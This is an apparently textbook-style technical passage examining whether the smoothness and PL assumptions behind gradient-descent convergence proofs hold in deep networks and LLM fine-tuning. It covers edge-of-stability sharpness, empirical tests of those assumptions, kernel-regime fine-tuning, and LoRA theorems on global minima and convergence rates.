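The PL condition keeps the gradient large while there is excess loss, but a gradient step lowers the loss only if it doesn't overshoot. The proof rules out overshooting by assuming a smoothness bound β and a step size η of at most 1/β. No single β holds everywhere for a real network, and the curvature along the training path depends partly on the step size.

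### Why no single β fits a network

Kinks in the activation function are the simplest cause of non-smoothness. The ReLU activation outputs max(0, w), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at w = 0. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 0 at w = −0.001 and about −1 at w = 0.001. A change of about 1 over a distance of 0.002 requires a β of at least about 500, and the required β grows without limit as the two points approach 0 from either side.

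Many language models use activations without kinks, but the curvature of the loss can still be unbounded because every deep network multiplies layers together. Take a model with output w₁w₂, target 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The second derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂², which is 100 at w₂ = 10 and a million at w₂ = 1,000. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, can be high even when the loss is zero. It is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and about a million at (1,000, 0.001), although both settings fit the target perfectly. LoRA has the same problem because it trains a product of two matrices.

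Attention layers also multiply parameters, because they score each token by the dot product of a query and a key, which both come from trained matrices. A softmax function turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, but bounding the weights does not bound the curvature of the loss. Suppose a layer divides its attention between two tokens with values 1 and 0, and their scores differ by ab, where a and b are parameters. The output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ). If the loss is half the squared error, its second derivative with respect to a at a = 0 is b²/16 for any target, so it is 1 at b = 4 and 625 at b = 100.

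### Local smoothness

Theorists have proposed several weaker conditions. Riabinin, Khaled and Richtárik (2025), in *A Novel Unified Parametric Assumption for Nonconvex Optimization*, list local, directional and generalized smoothness. Local smoothness requires a bound only within a region U:

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β_U‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′ in U

A network with smooth activations satisfies this condition in every bounded region U, with a smoothness constant β_U that depends on the region. The convergence proof still works if the step size η is at most 1/β_U and training stays inside U, including on the straight lines between successive parameter settings. But the path of training depends on η, so anyone applying the theorem has to establish the step size, the region and the smoothness constant together.

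Local smoothness guarantees very little unless training stays within a fixed region. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions and Applicability to Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Patel and Varner, 2024) cites constructed examples in which common gradient methods make the excess loss diverge while the gradient stays bounded away from zero. Older optimization methods reduced this danger by rejecting any step that raised the loss, but the usual optimizers for neural networks don't check for this.

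### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different relaxation in 2020, known as (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. (L₀ and L₁ are constants here, not losses.) It lets the curvature increase with the length of the gradient. One version requires, for θ′ near θ,

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇L(θ)‖)‖θ − θ′‖

Setting L₁ = 0 gives ordinary smoothness with β = L₀. The function eʷ has no global β, but its curvature always equals its gradient, so it satisfies this type of bound with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1.

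The descent argument carries over with L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖ in place of β. If the step size is η = 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖), then

L(next) ≤ L − ‖∇L‖²/(2(L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖))

Gradient descent therefore reaches a gradient of length ε within 2Δ(L₀/ε² + L₁/ε) steps, where Δ is the initial excess loss. For L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 22,000 steps, compared with 2,000,000 under ordinary smoothness with β = 100.

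With the PL condition added, the loss again converges to its minimum. When the gradient norm is at most L₀/L₁, each step removes at least a fraction μ/(2L₀) of the excess loss. When the norm is larger, each step lowers the loss by at least L₀/(4L₁²), which can happen only a limited number of times.

These guarantees require the step size to shrink when the gradient is large, which rules out a fixed step size. Gradient clipping roughly meets this requirement by capping the length of the gradient used in each step.

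Even this condition fails globally for some very simple networks. Patel and Varner study a network with four one-dimensional layers and no nonlinear activations between them, trained to classify two examples. Up to constants, its loss is

log(1 + exp(−x₁x₂x₃x₄))

With the settings (1/n, 1, 1, n log n), the gradient has length about 7 and the sharpness is at least 47,000 when n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000, the gradient's length has doubled, while the lower bound on the sharpness has grown 4,000-fold. No choice of L₀ and L₁ makes the smoothness bound hold as n keeps growing, even if the gradient in the bound is raised to a higher power. Patel and Varner extend the result to wider and deeper linear networks and recommend proving such conditions for a class of networks before assuming them.

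The counterexample shows that the smoothness condition does not hold everywhere in parameter space. However, it uses extremely unbalanced weights, which a fine-tuning run may never approach, so the condition could still hold along the training path.

### The edge of stability

One could try to measure the sharpness along the path that training actually takes, then choose a step size below its reciprocal. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues found that this may not work. They studied full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step.

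The threshold comes from the simplest curved loss, ½λx², whose sharpness is λ. A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks in magnitude. With λ = 210, the factor is −1.1 and the oscillation grows. The threshold is λ = 2/η, or 200 here.

In a neural network, the sharpness changes as training proceeds. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, describe the typical sequence at a constant step size:

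1. The sharpness falls briefly at the start.
2. It then rises steadily, which researchers call progressive sharpening.
3. When it reaches about 2/η, the parameters begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction.
4. The sharpness stops rising and hovers around 2/η, and training continues instead of diverging.

A small example shows how the oscillation can limit the sharpness. Suppose the loss includes a term ½sx², where the trainable parameter s sets the curvature in x. The gradient of this term with respect to s is ½x², so the term lowers s by ηx²/2 at each step. If the rest of the loss pushes s above 2/η, x oscillates more widely, and the larger x² brings s back down. Once s is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and s can rise again. Damian and colleagues called this feedback self-stabilization. Cohen and colleagues later developed the theory of central flows, which averages out the oscillation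 and describes the smoothed path with a differential equation.

This is a serious problem for the convergence proof, which guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖². If β = 2/η, that guaranteed decrease is zero. Choosing a smaller step may not restore it. With η = 0.01, the sharpness settles near 200, and the proof then requires η ≤ 0.005. But after retraining with η = 0.005, the sharpness can climb to 400, and the proof requires η ≤ 0.0025.

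Sharpness can level off before it reaches the threshold of 2/η, where η is the step size. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that progressive sharpening occurs only if the level at which the sharpness would stabilize is above its initial value and the effective learning rate (another name for the step size) is small enough for it to rise. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reproduces both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in a linear network with one neuron per layer, so neither requires a large or complicated model. The sharpness may stay well below 2/η in a short fine-tuning run with a small step size, but confirming this requires measuring it.

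### Sharpness in large language models

Developers rarely fine-tune with full-batch gradient descent, so 2/η is often the wrong threshold. With random batches, each step uses a different loss function with its own gradient and Hessian. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that stability then depends on the distribution of these losses, and replaces full-batch sharpness with a quantity called batch sharpness.

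The optimizer matters as well. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. Kalra and colleagues show that the relevant sharpness is then that of a rescaled Hessian, with the threshold

(2/η − γ)(1 + m)/(1 − m)

where γ is the strength of weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) and m is the momentum parameter. With m = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, the threshold is 38/η, or 3.8 million for η = 0.00001.

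Measuring the sharpness of a large model directly takes a lot of computation, and most studies only measure models with up to about 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead look for the smallest step size η_c that would raise the loss along the optimizer's next update, and define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. Finding η_c takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

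For plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is close to what the proof requires. When the loss is approximately quadratic along the step, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient in its direction. Suppose one direction has curvature 1,000 and carries 1% of the squared gradient, while all the others have curvature 10. The sharpness is 1,000, but the average is 19.9. A step size of 0.05 lowers the loss at the next step, although a proof based on the sharpness would allow at most 0.001.

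This margin can disappear later in training. Kalra and colleagues found that in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped to 2/η.

They also measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Progressive sharpening continued through pre-training and a later stage called mid-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In smaller transformers trained with AdamW, the rescaled sharpness stayed at its threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose again when the learning rate was lowered.

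Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) concludes that this makes the pretrained model sharper. Fine-tuning may therefore begin in an unusually sharp region. If the initial step size is above the stability threshold, the first steps can move the parameters out of the region around the starting point. A theorem that assumes a local PL condition in that region would then no longer apply.

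Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each on a dataset of human preferences about assistant replies. For one model, they recorded the loss along the line between successive parameter settings during the first 100 steps and found it convex on average. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because a convex function can be arbitrarily steep. They also caution that there is "no definitive proof" that large language models follow the edge-of-stability pattern, since their training uses random batches, adaptive optimizers and usually a single pass through the data.

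Kalra and colleagues also measured how sharply the pre-training loss curves along the updates from training on new data. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved with steps large enough to leave the region where pre-training loss is low. Smaller steps that stayed in this region gave better results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A smoothness bound for the fine-tuning loss does not cover the pre-training loss, so a step that is safe for the fine-tuning loss can still raise the pre-training loss.

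### Measuring the quantities used in proofs

*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tests these assumptions most directly. It measures the quantities that convergence proofs need to control, because a proof may still work if these behave well, even when the global assumption is false.

They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They also trained two language models from scratch for a million steps each: BERT (110 million parameters) on the web-text collection C4, and GPT-2 (124 million) on the Pile, another text collection. They ran each task with both AdamW and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one. They tuned the learning rates for each optimizer and checked their methods on simple convex problems, where the measurements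 matched theory.

Each smoothness estimate was the size of the change in one batch's gradient between two successive parameter settings, divided by the distance between those settings. The estimates stayed bounded, but in many runs they were between 10³ and 10⁶. With μ = 0.1 and η = 1/β, the PL theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in excess loss within about 69,000 steps if β = 10³, and within about 69 million if β = 10⁶. Each estimate is a lower bound on β for that batch's loss, but the loss averaged over all the data may be smoother.

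The estimates rose when the learning rate fell. In most of the runs with a constant learning rate, they dropped, then climbed and levelled off, much as at the edge of stability. Tran and colleagues could also compute the sharpness on two smaller networks, and there the estimates followed it closely.

Their second measure, the convexity ratio, tests whether the gradient points away from a known solution θ*, the end point of an earlier run:

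sum of ∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) over all steps ÷ sum of (L(θ) − L(θ*)) over all steps

For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. If the ratio is 0.1, the standard convex proof still works, but its bound is ten times weaker. If the ratio is negative, the gradient on balance pushed the parameters away from θ*, and the proof fails.

The third measure, the update correlation, is the inner product of the latest update with the gradient at the new parameters, computed on a fresh batch. Reusing the old batch would bias the result, because that batch also determined the update. A positive value means the loss is rising in the direction the parameters just moved.

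| Task | Convexity ratio | Average update correlation | Length of the full gradient during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Convex with AdamW, above 0.5 with momentum | Positive | Fell |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Strongly non-convex | Positive | Rose |
| BERT on C4 | Between 0.1 and 1 | Positive | Fell with AdamW |
| GPT-2 on the Pile | Negative | Negative, but positive after shuffling | Hardly fell |

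The convexity ratios for GPT-2 may be negative only because Tran and colleagues compared each run with a single solution. A network usually has many equivalent solutions, and a run can move away from one while approaching another.

The update correlations are harder to reconcile with the standard proof. For exact gradient descent, smoothness implies that the correlation is at most −η(1 − ηβ)‖∇L‖², which is negative whenever η < 1/β. With random batches, the average should also be negative under standard proofs, which assume a step size small enough for progress along the gradient to outweigh the effect of curvature. The measured averages were positive in almost every deep-learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, where the average also became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or switched to C4.

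Training can succeed even when the correlation is positive. For the loss ½λx² with ηλ = 1.5, a step takes x to −0.5x and cuts the loss by 75%. The step crosses the minimum, so the new gradient points in the same direction as the step. The training runs did reduce the loss, but at step sizes for which the usual proof cannot account for the reduction.

For a β-smooth loss, ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2β(L − L*), so if the gradient grows while the excess loss L − L* shrinks, as happened on ImageNet, the lower bound on β keeps rising. The growing gradient also means that training was moving away from the small gradient that a convergence theorem would guarantee.

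Tran and colleagues tested one alternative that avoids smoothness altogether. They multiplied each update by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. If Δ is the update before this scaling, then

expected change in loss = expected value of ∇L(θ(next))·Δ

If each update is multiplied by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in loss exactly equals the expected inner product of the unscaled update and the gradient at the new point. This requires no bound on curvature. In a GPT-2 run, the sum of these inner products closely followed the actual change in loss. Theorems based on this method guarantee that the gradients average out to nearly zero over a small neighbourhood, which is weaker than reaching a minimum. They also apply only if the developer uses the random scaling, which is not part of ordinary fine-tuning.

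All these experiments date from 2024 and involve image classification or pre-training. As of late 2026, no equivalent set of measurements appears to exist for fine-tuning. The results could be better there, because fine-tuning runs are shorter, use smaller learning rates and start closer to a good solution, but the sharper starting point could also make them worse.

### A test of layer-wise smoothness

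Tran and colleagues looked for a single bound on curvature. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, tests whether (L₀, L₁)-smoothness fits better when each layer has its own constants. For layer i, with parameters θᵢ and gradient ∇ᵢL, the condition is

‖∇ᵢL(θ) − ∇ᵢL(θ′)‖ ≤ (L₀ᵢ + L₁ᵢ‖∇ᵢL(θ)‖)‖θᵢ − θ′ᵢ‖

where each layer may use a different way of measuring length.

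This condition cannot hold for all θ and θ′ in a deep network. If θ and θ′ differ only in layers other than i, the right side is zero, so the gradient for layer i would have to be the same at both. But in the model with output w₁w₂, the gradient for w₁ depends on w₂. Shulgin notes that the proofs use the condition only between successive training steps, where all the layers move together. It is therefore best understood as a claim about the training path.

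Under this condition, the thesis proves that an optimizer with suitable step sizes for each layer reaches a small gradient at some step. With exact gradients, the number of steps required has the same 1/ε² and 1/ε terms as before. With random batches, the gradient bound after K steps shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps.

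Shulgin trained NanoGPT, an open version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on web text for 5,000 steps. The optimizer, Scion, moves each layer a fixed distance per step. At each step, Shulgin divided the change in each layer's gradient by the distance the layer had moved, then chose L₀ᵢ and L₁ᵢ to fit these ratios. The fitted curves followed the measurements closely, and much better than a constant β did. L₀ᵢ was close to zero in every layer. Similar patterns appeared with AdamW, with GPT-2 models of about 355 and 774 million parameters, and with a small image classifier.

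The fit also roughly predicted how far each layer should move per step. In the AdamW run, L₁ᵢ was 20 to 30 times smaller for the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, than for the other layers. When L₀ᵢ is near zero, the theoretical step size for each layer is about 1/L₁ᵢ, so the embedding layer should move 20 to 30 times as far as the others. The best step sizes found by trial and error were 1.08 for the embedding layer and 0.018 for the others. The embedding layer did need the larger step, but the ratio was 60, two to three times the prediction.

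Shulgin compared gradients from different batches, so random variation between batches adds to the apparent curvature. Tran and colleagues avoided this by computing both gradients on the same batch. Suppose the gradients were pure noise of typical length g, unaffected by the parameters. Two independent gradients would differ by about 1.4g, and dividing by a fixed distance t would give 1.4g/t. The fit would then find L₀ᵢ = 0 and L₁ᵢ = 1.4/t, even though the loss had no such curvature. This example doesn't show that noise produced Shulgin's result, but repeating the measurement with one batch for both gradients would distinguish noise from real curvature.

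Even a perfect fit along one path can show only that a constant β describes the run badly and that another formula describes it better, not that the inequality holds on a different dataset, with a different step size or at parameter settings the run never visited. The ratios also compare only the end points of each step, while the proof requires a bound on the loss between them. Shulgin chose the constants after seeing the run, so the fit is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. A stronger test would fix the constants early in a run, then check the inequality on the remaining steps and in a run with a new random seed.

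### Accurate predictions from a false assumption

A defender of convergence theory could reply that a theorem may predict training well even if its assumptions are false. The best example is Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*. They used a bound that needs no smoothness but does assume a convex loss, which is false for neural networks. With a well-chosen constant learning rate, the expected excess loss after T steps is at most about

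DG√((1 + log T)/T)

where D is the distance from the starting point to a solution and G bounds the typical length of the batch gradients.

Developers often keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and then lower it to zero in a "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly. The convex bound drops in the same way, and the cooldown removes the bound's logarithmic term. This match depends on using a bound for the final parameters, since a bound for the best parameters found so far has a different shape. It also requires gradients that do not shrink to zero, which agrees with Tran and colleagues' GPT-2 measurements.

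Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose learning rates for new runs. They had tuned language models with 124 and 210 million parameters for 50,000 steps and wanted to train them for longer. They calculated from the bound that the learning rate should be multiplied by 0.525 for a run twice as long and by 0.375 for one four times as long. Using these lower rates instead of the original one reduced the loss on held-out text by about 0.01. At the original rate, the same improvement would have taken about 6% more training in the 100,000-step run and 7.25% more in the 200,000-step run.

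Another test started from the known best learning rate for a schedule that spends the last 20% of training in cooldown. The theory predicted that a schedule that declines throughout would need about twice that rate. Experiments with the 124-million-parameter model agreed almost exactly, and the final loss was 2.9535 instead of 2.9660.

These predictions were checked on new runs, and they are more impressive because GPT-2, a model of similar size, had negative convexity ratios. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the convex theory works so well. They also point out that the bound is for stochastic gradient descent, while they trained their language models with AdamW.

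The predictions concern which learning rate or schedule works better. The unknown values of D and G largely cancel out of these comparisons, but they still affect a guarantee about how low the loss will be. Even a perfect record of predicting the best schedule would therefore not provide a bound on the final loss of a fine-tuning run. The experiments also covered only pre-training, where the model sees each example about once and the loss on new text stays close to the training loss. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, which can widen the gap between the two losses.

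## Theorems about supervised fine-tuning

Many of the theorems above assume that training starts from random parameters. Fine-tuning could suit convergence theory better than training from scratch does. A pretrained model often already has a fairly low loss on the new task, and the region in which Liu and colleagues need their PL* condition to hold shrinks in proportion to the initial error. Fine-tuning also tends to move the parameters only a short distance, which limits how much the tangent kernel and the curvature can change. If the dataset is small, the model also has many more parameters than outputs to fit.

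*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) finds that pre-training can make LoRA fine-tuning worse in single-index models, whose output depends on the input through only one direction. It also notes that earlier LoRA theory usually treats the pretrained weights as random or unstructured, and so cannot make use of a good starting point.

### The kernel view of fine-tuning

The simplest way to use the short distance is to assume that the model's outputs F change linearly with the parameters. If θ₀ is the pretrained setting, δ the change made by fine-tuning and J the matrix of output derivatives at θ₀, then

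F(θ₀ + δ) ≈ F(θ₀) + Jδ

If this holds throughout training, the tangent kernel stays fixed. Under squared loss, measuring its smallest eigenvalue once before training would then give a valid μ for the whole run. Under cross-entropy there is still no uniform μ, but the loss becomes convex in δ, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks and drew five datasets for each, with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was ___" and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible".

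They counted a run as kernel behaviour if it met three criteria:

- A classifier built from the kernel alone reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries changed by a relative distance of less than 2 on average.

Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met the criteria. The table compares test accuracy on some of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

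| Task | Fine-tuned model | Kernel alone | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% | Yes |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% | Yes |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% | Mixed |
| Polarity of short opinions (MPQA) | 84.8% | 81.2% | No |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% | No |
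| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% | No |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% | No |

On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer did not stay in the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that it would have stayed there with a very small learning rate instead of the one that gave the best accuracy.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" attributes the clear failures of the kernel approximation to the prompts. Its theorem covers networks of unlimited width and predicts kernel behaviour if the pretrained model, given the prompt, can already solve the task. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do. In MNLI and SNLI, the answer "Maybe" joined two sentences into an ungrammatical one. Safety training often aims to teach something the pretrained model does not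 already do, such as refusing a request it would otherwise answer. Such a task may be closer to TREC than to classifying film reviews, though the experiments did not include one.

The criteria are also lenient for use in a convergence proof. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. An average relative change just under 2 would allow a typical kernel entry to change by almost twice its size, whereas the PL proof needs the smallest eigenvalue to stay above zero. The experiments therefore support the kernel view as a rough description of fine-tuning on some small classification tasks, but they do not establish a value of μ.

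### LoRA on a linearized model

LoRA's trainable matrices A and B affect the model only through their product. Even if the loss is convex in that product, it is not convex in A and B jointly, which is why the earlier w₁w₂ example has a saddle point at the origin.

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, asked whether this product can create bad local minima when the model is otherwise linear. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel.) For N training examples with K outputs each, they proved that it creates none if the LoRA rank r satisfies

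r(r + 1)/2 > KN

With 32 examples and two classes, KN is 64 and rank 11 is enough. The 1,000 two-way labels considered earlier would need rank 63. The 2 million target tokens with a 32,000-token vocabulary would need a rank of about 358,000, but a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096.

The theorem applies only after someone adds a small random perturbation to the loss. It holds for almost every perturbation, however small, but may not hold for the original loss. The perturbation makes the solution only slightly worse. If its size is at most ε, the solution's regularized loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2ε times the nuclear norm of the best update. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its independent directions. If ε is 0.001 and the nuclear norm is 10, the excess loss is at most 0.02.

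Jang and colleagues tested the result on six language tasks with 32 examples each. Runs with different ranks reached the same final loss, but lower-rank runs took longer. The experiment used a linearized copy of RoBERTa-base, so it tests the theorem under the linearity the theorem assumes and does not show that the real model behaves linearly.

### LoRA without linearization

*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) does not use the linear approximation. Its theorem is probably the most useful for judging a real LoRA run, because it describes what a bad outcome would look like.

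Let X be the product of the two LoRA matrices, which is the total change to a pretrained weight matrix, and let L(X) be the fine-tuning loss. Weight decay of strength λ on the LoRA matrices is equivalent to minimizing

L(X) + λ‖X‖∗

over updates X of rank at most r, where ‖X‖∗ is the nuclear norm. (AdamW applies weight decay differently, so the equivalence is not exact for it.) The nuclear norm penalty favours solutions of low rank.

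The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that full fine-tuning with this penalty has a global minimizer X* whose rank r* is no larger than the LoRA rank r. The second, restricted strong convexity, requires a constant α > 0 such that

(∇L(X) − ∇L(X*))·(X − X*) ≥ α‖X − X*‖²

for every X of rank at most r within a distance D of X*. This means that the gradient pulls any such X back towards the minimizer. The third, restricted smoothness, bounds the curvature at the same points by a constant β, but only in certain low-rank directions. Ordinary strong convexity and smoothness would require such bounds for all updates.

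Now suppose that training reaches a second-order stationary point X within the distance D. Write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for its singular values, from largest to smallest. Kim and colleagues prove the following:

- If β < 2α, X is a global minimum.
- If β ≥ 2α, X is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses the full rank r, with σᵣ ≥ (2α/β)σᵣ*.

A bad solution must also lie at least a certain distance from the minimizer:

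‖X − X*‖² ≥ (sum of σₛ² for s from r* + 1 to r) / (1 − 2ασᵣ*/(βσᵣ))

The proof shows why a bad solution must have the full rank r. If X has rank below r, the LoRA matrices have a spare direction in which they can add any small rank-one matrix to X. At a second-order stationary point, no such addition lowers the penalized loss. Restricted strong convexity then implies that X equals X*. The argument still works if the spare direction is slightly in use, up to the threshold (2α/β)σᵣ*.

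### Detecting a bad solution

A bad LoRA solution can be detected from the trained weights with just a singular value decomposition of X, whereas an ordinary bad local minimum can be hard to recognize because nobody knows the value of L*.

Suppose r = 8, r* = 3 and 2α/β = 0.25, and the trained update X has singular values 1, 0.8 and 0.6, followed by five values of 0.01. The threshold is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The eighth singular value, 0.01, is below it, so if X is a second-order stationary point within the region, it is a global minimum. If the last five values were 0.3 instead, X would be a bad solution.

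Kim and colleagues produced such a failure by starting both LoRA matrices from large random values. Training got stuck at a solution with high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Runs from three smaller random starts, and from the usual start with one matrix at zero, all reached what they identified as the global minimum. Kim and colleagues argue that the usual start makes failure unlikely, because training begins at X = 0, close to small solutions, and weight decay favours low rank. The argument is plausible but not a proof. Their bound on the size of the minimizer, ‖X*‖∗ ≤ L(0)/λ, is loose. With λ = 0.01 and an initial loss of 0.69, the loss from guessing between two answers, it allows a nuclear norm of 69.

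"Large norm" is also relative. Halving all the singular values halves the bound on the distance, so the theorem sets no absolute minimum size for a bad solution. The pattern of singular values is a more reliable sign of a bad solution than the norm.

The theorem describes second-order stationary points, but a training run may stop before reaching one. Also, the result that gradient descent avoids saddle points with probability one assumes a fully random start, whereas LoRA initializes one matrix to exactly zero. This second gap is probably harmless, since noise from random batches also helps training leave saddle points. A more serious limit is that the check only detects failure to minimize the training loss, so an unwanted solution that reaches the minimum would pass.

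### Testing the assumptions

Kim and colleagues tested their assumptions by fine-tuning the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base on SST-2. To find r*, they ran full fine-tuning with the nuclear norm penalty. Without weight decay, the solution had rank 749 out of 768. The rank fell to 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at λ = 0.005 and 3 at λ = 0.01. The low-rank assumption is reasonable with enough weight decay but fails badly without any. They say that λ of at least 0.001 brings the rank below typical LoRA ranks of 4 to 16, but the rank they measured at λ = 0.001 was 107. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset, weight decay also lowered the rank but significantly reduced accuracy.

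An extension of the theorem covers minimizers that are only approximately low rank, but the approximation must be very close. To guarantee a solution within ε of the minimizer, the approximation error has to shrink faster than ε³.

These are the ranks at the point where full fine-tuning ended, which may not be a global minimum. The fine-tuning used proximal gradient descent, which reliably finds the global minimum of a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

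They then estimated α and β from 1,000 random samples within a distance of 5 from the end point, using λ = 0.01. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so they did this only for the query and value matrices of the last layer. The table gives the results for the value matrix, which had the higher ratios. The last column follows from the theorem.

| LoRA rank | α | β | β/α | Smallest singular value of a bad solution, relative to σᵣ* |
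|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 321 | 0.6% |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | – | Theorem does not apply |

No tested rank has β below 2α, so the theorem does not exclude bad minima at any of them. At rank 64, α is negative, so the theorem does not apply.

The warning sign also becomes harder to interpret as the rank grows. In the example above, the smallest singular value of 0.01 was far below the rank-8 threshold of 0.15. At rank 32 the threshold would be about 0.004, so the same value would be above it and would indicate a bad solution. A run that stops slightly early could easily leave singular values of this size.

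The true ratios may be worse than those in the table. The estimates of α and β are the lowest and highest sampled values, so the true α can only be the same or lower, and the true β the same or higher. If the convexity condition failed in 0.1% of the sampled region, 1,000 random draws would miss every failure about 37% of the time. Training also does not visit points at random, so its path could include a failure too rare for sampling to find.

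The measurements are still more than most convergence papers offer. They make the assumptions plausible at ranks 8 and 16 for one layer of one small model, on a task that also showed kernel behaviour. They are not evidence about a large model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests.

### Whether a higher rank helps

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, extend the guarantee to less favourable values of β/α. They prove that every second-order stationary point is a global minimum if

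r/r* > (β/α − 1)²

At r = r*, this is the familiar requirement that β < 2α. Extra rank can compensate for a less favourable loss, since the condition allows β/α up to 3 when r = 4r* and up to 5 when r = 16r*.

In the RoBERTa-base measurements, raising the rank r makes the condition harder to meet, because the required rank grows faster than r. At rank 8, the measured β/α was 8.0, which requires r to be about 49 times r*, or about 148 if r* = 3. At rank 32, the measured ratio would require r to be about 100,000 times r*. By rank 64, α was negative.

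This comparison is rough because the two papers define α and β slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues also need their bounds to hold only along the straight line between the solution and the minimizer, where the loss may be better behaved than at random points. They suggest choosing training data that improves the ratio, which would help without raising the rank. A developer would have to measure both constants at the rank in use before relying on their theorem for assurance.

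Other recent proofs establish convergence to a global minimum under stronger assumptions. *ODELoRA* (2026) proves linear convergence for a variant of LoRA by assuming that the loss is strongly convex. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that gradient descent on the LoRA matrices finds a global minimum, but it assumes a linear model with a quadratic loss. Such a model has no attention layers, and its loss is convex in the full weight matrix.

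### How fast LoRA converges

None of the results on bad minima shows how long training takes. Bounding the number of steps is hard mainly because the loss can be smooth in the full weight matrix without being smooth in A and B. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by assuming that A and B stay below a fixed size.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, drop that assumption. They require only that the original loss is smooth and bounded below. Their step size shrinks as the combined squared norm of A and B grows, and they show that this squared norm grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In the worst case the step size at step t is therefore proportional to 1/t. These step sizes add up to about log T after T steps, which gives

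smallest ‖∇L‖² during training ≤ C/log T

for some constant C, where the gradient is with respect to A and B.

A logarithmic bound improves slowly with the number of steps, T. Because log(T²) = 2 log T, halving the bound requires squaring T. If 1,000 steps give a certain bound on the squared gradient, halving that bound takes a million steps. Halving the bound on the gradient's length takes T⁴ steps, or a trillion, because the bound on the squared length must fall to a quarter.

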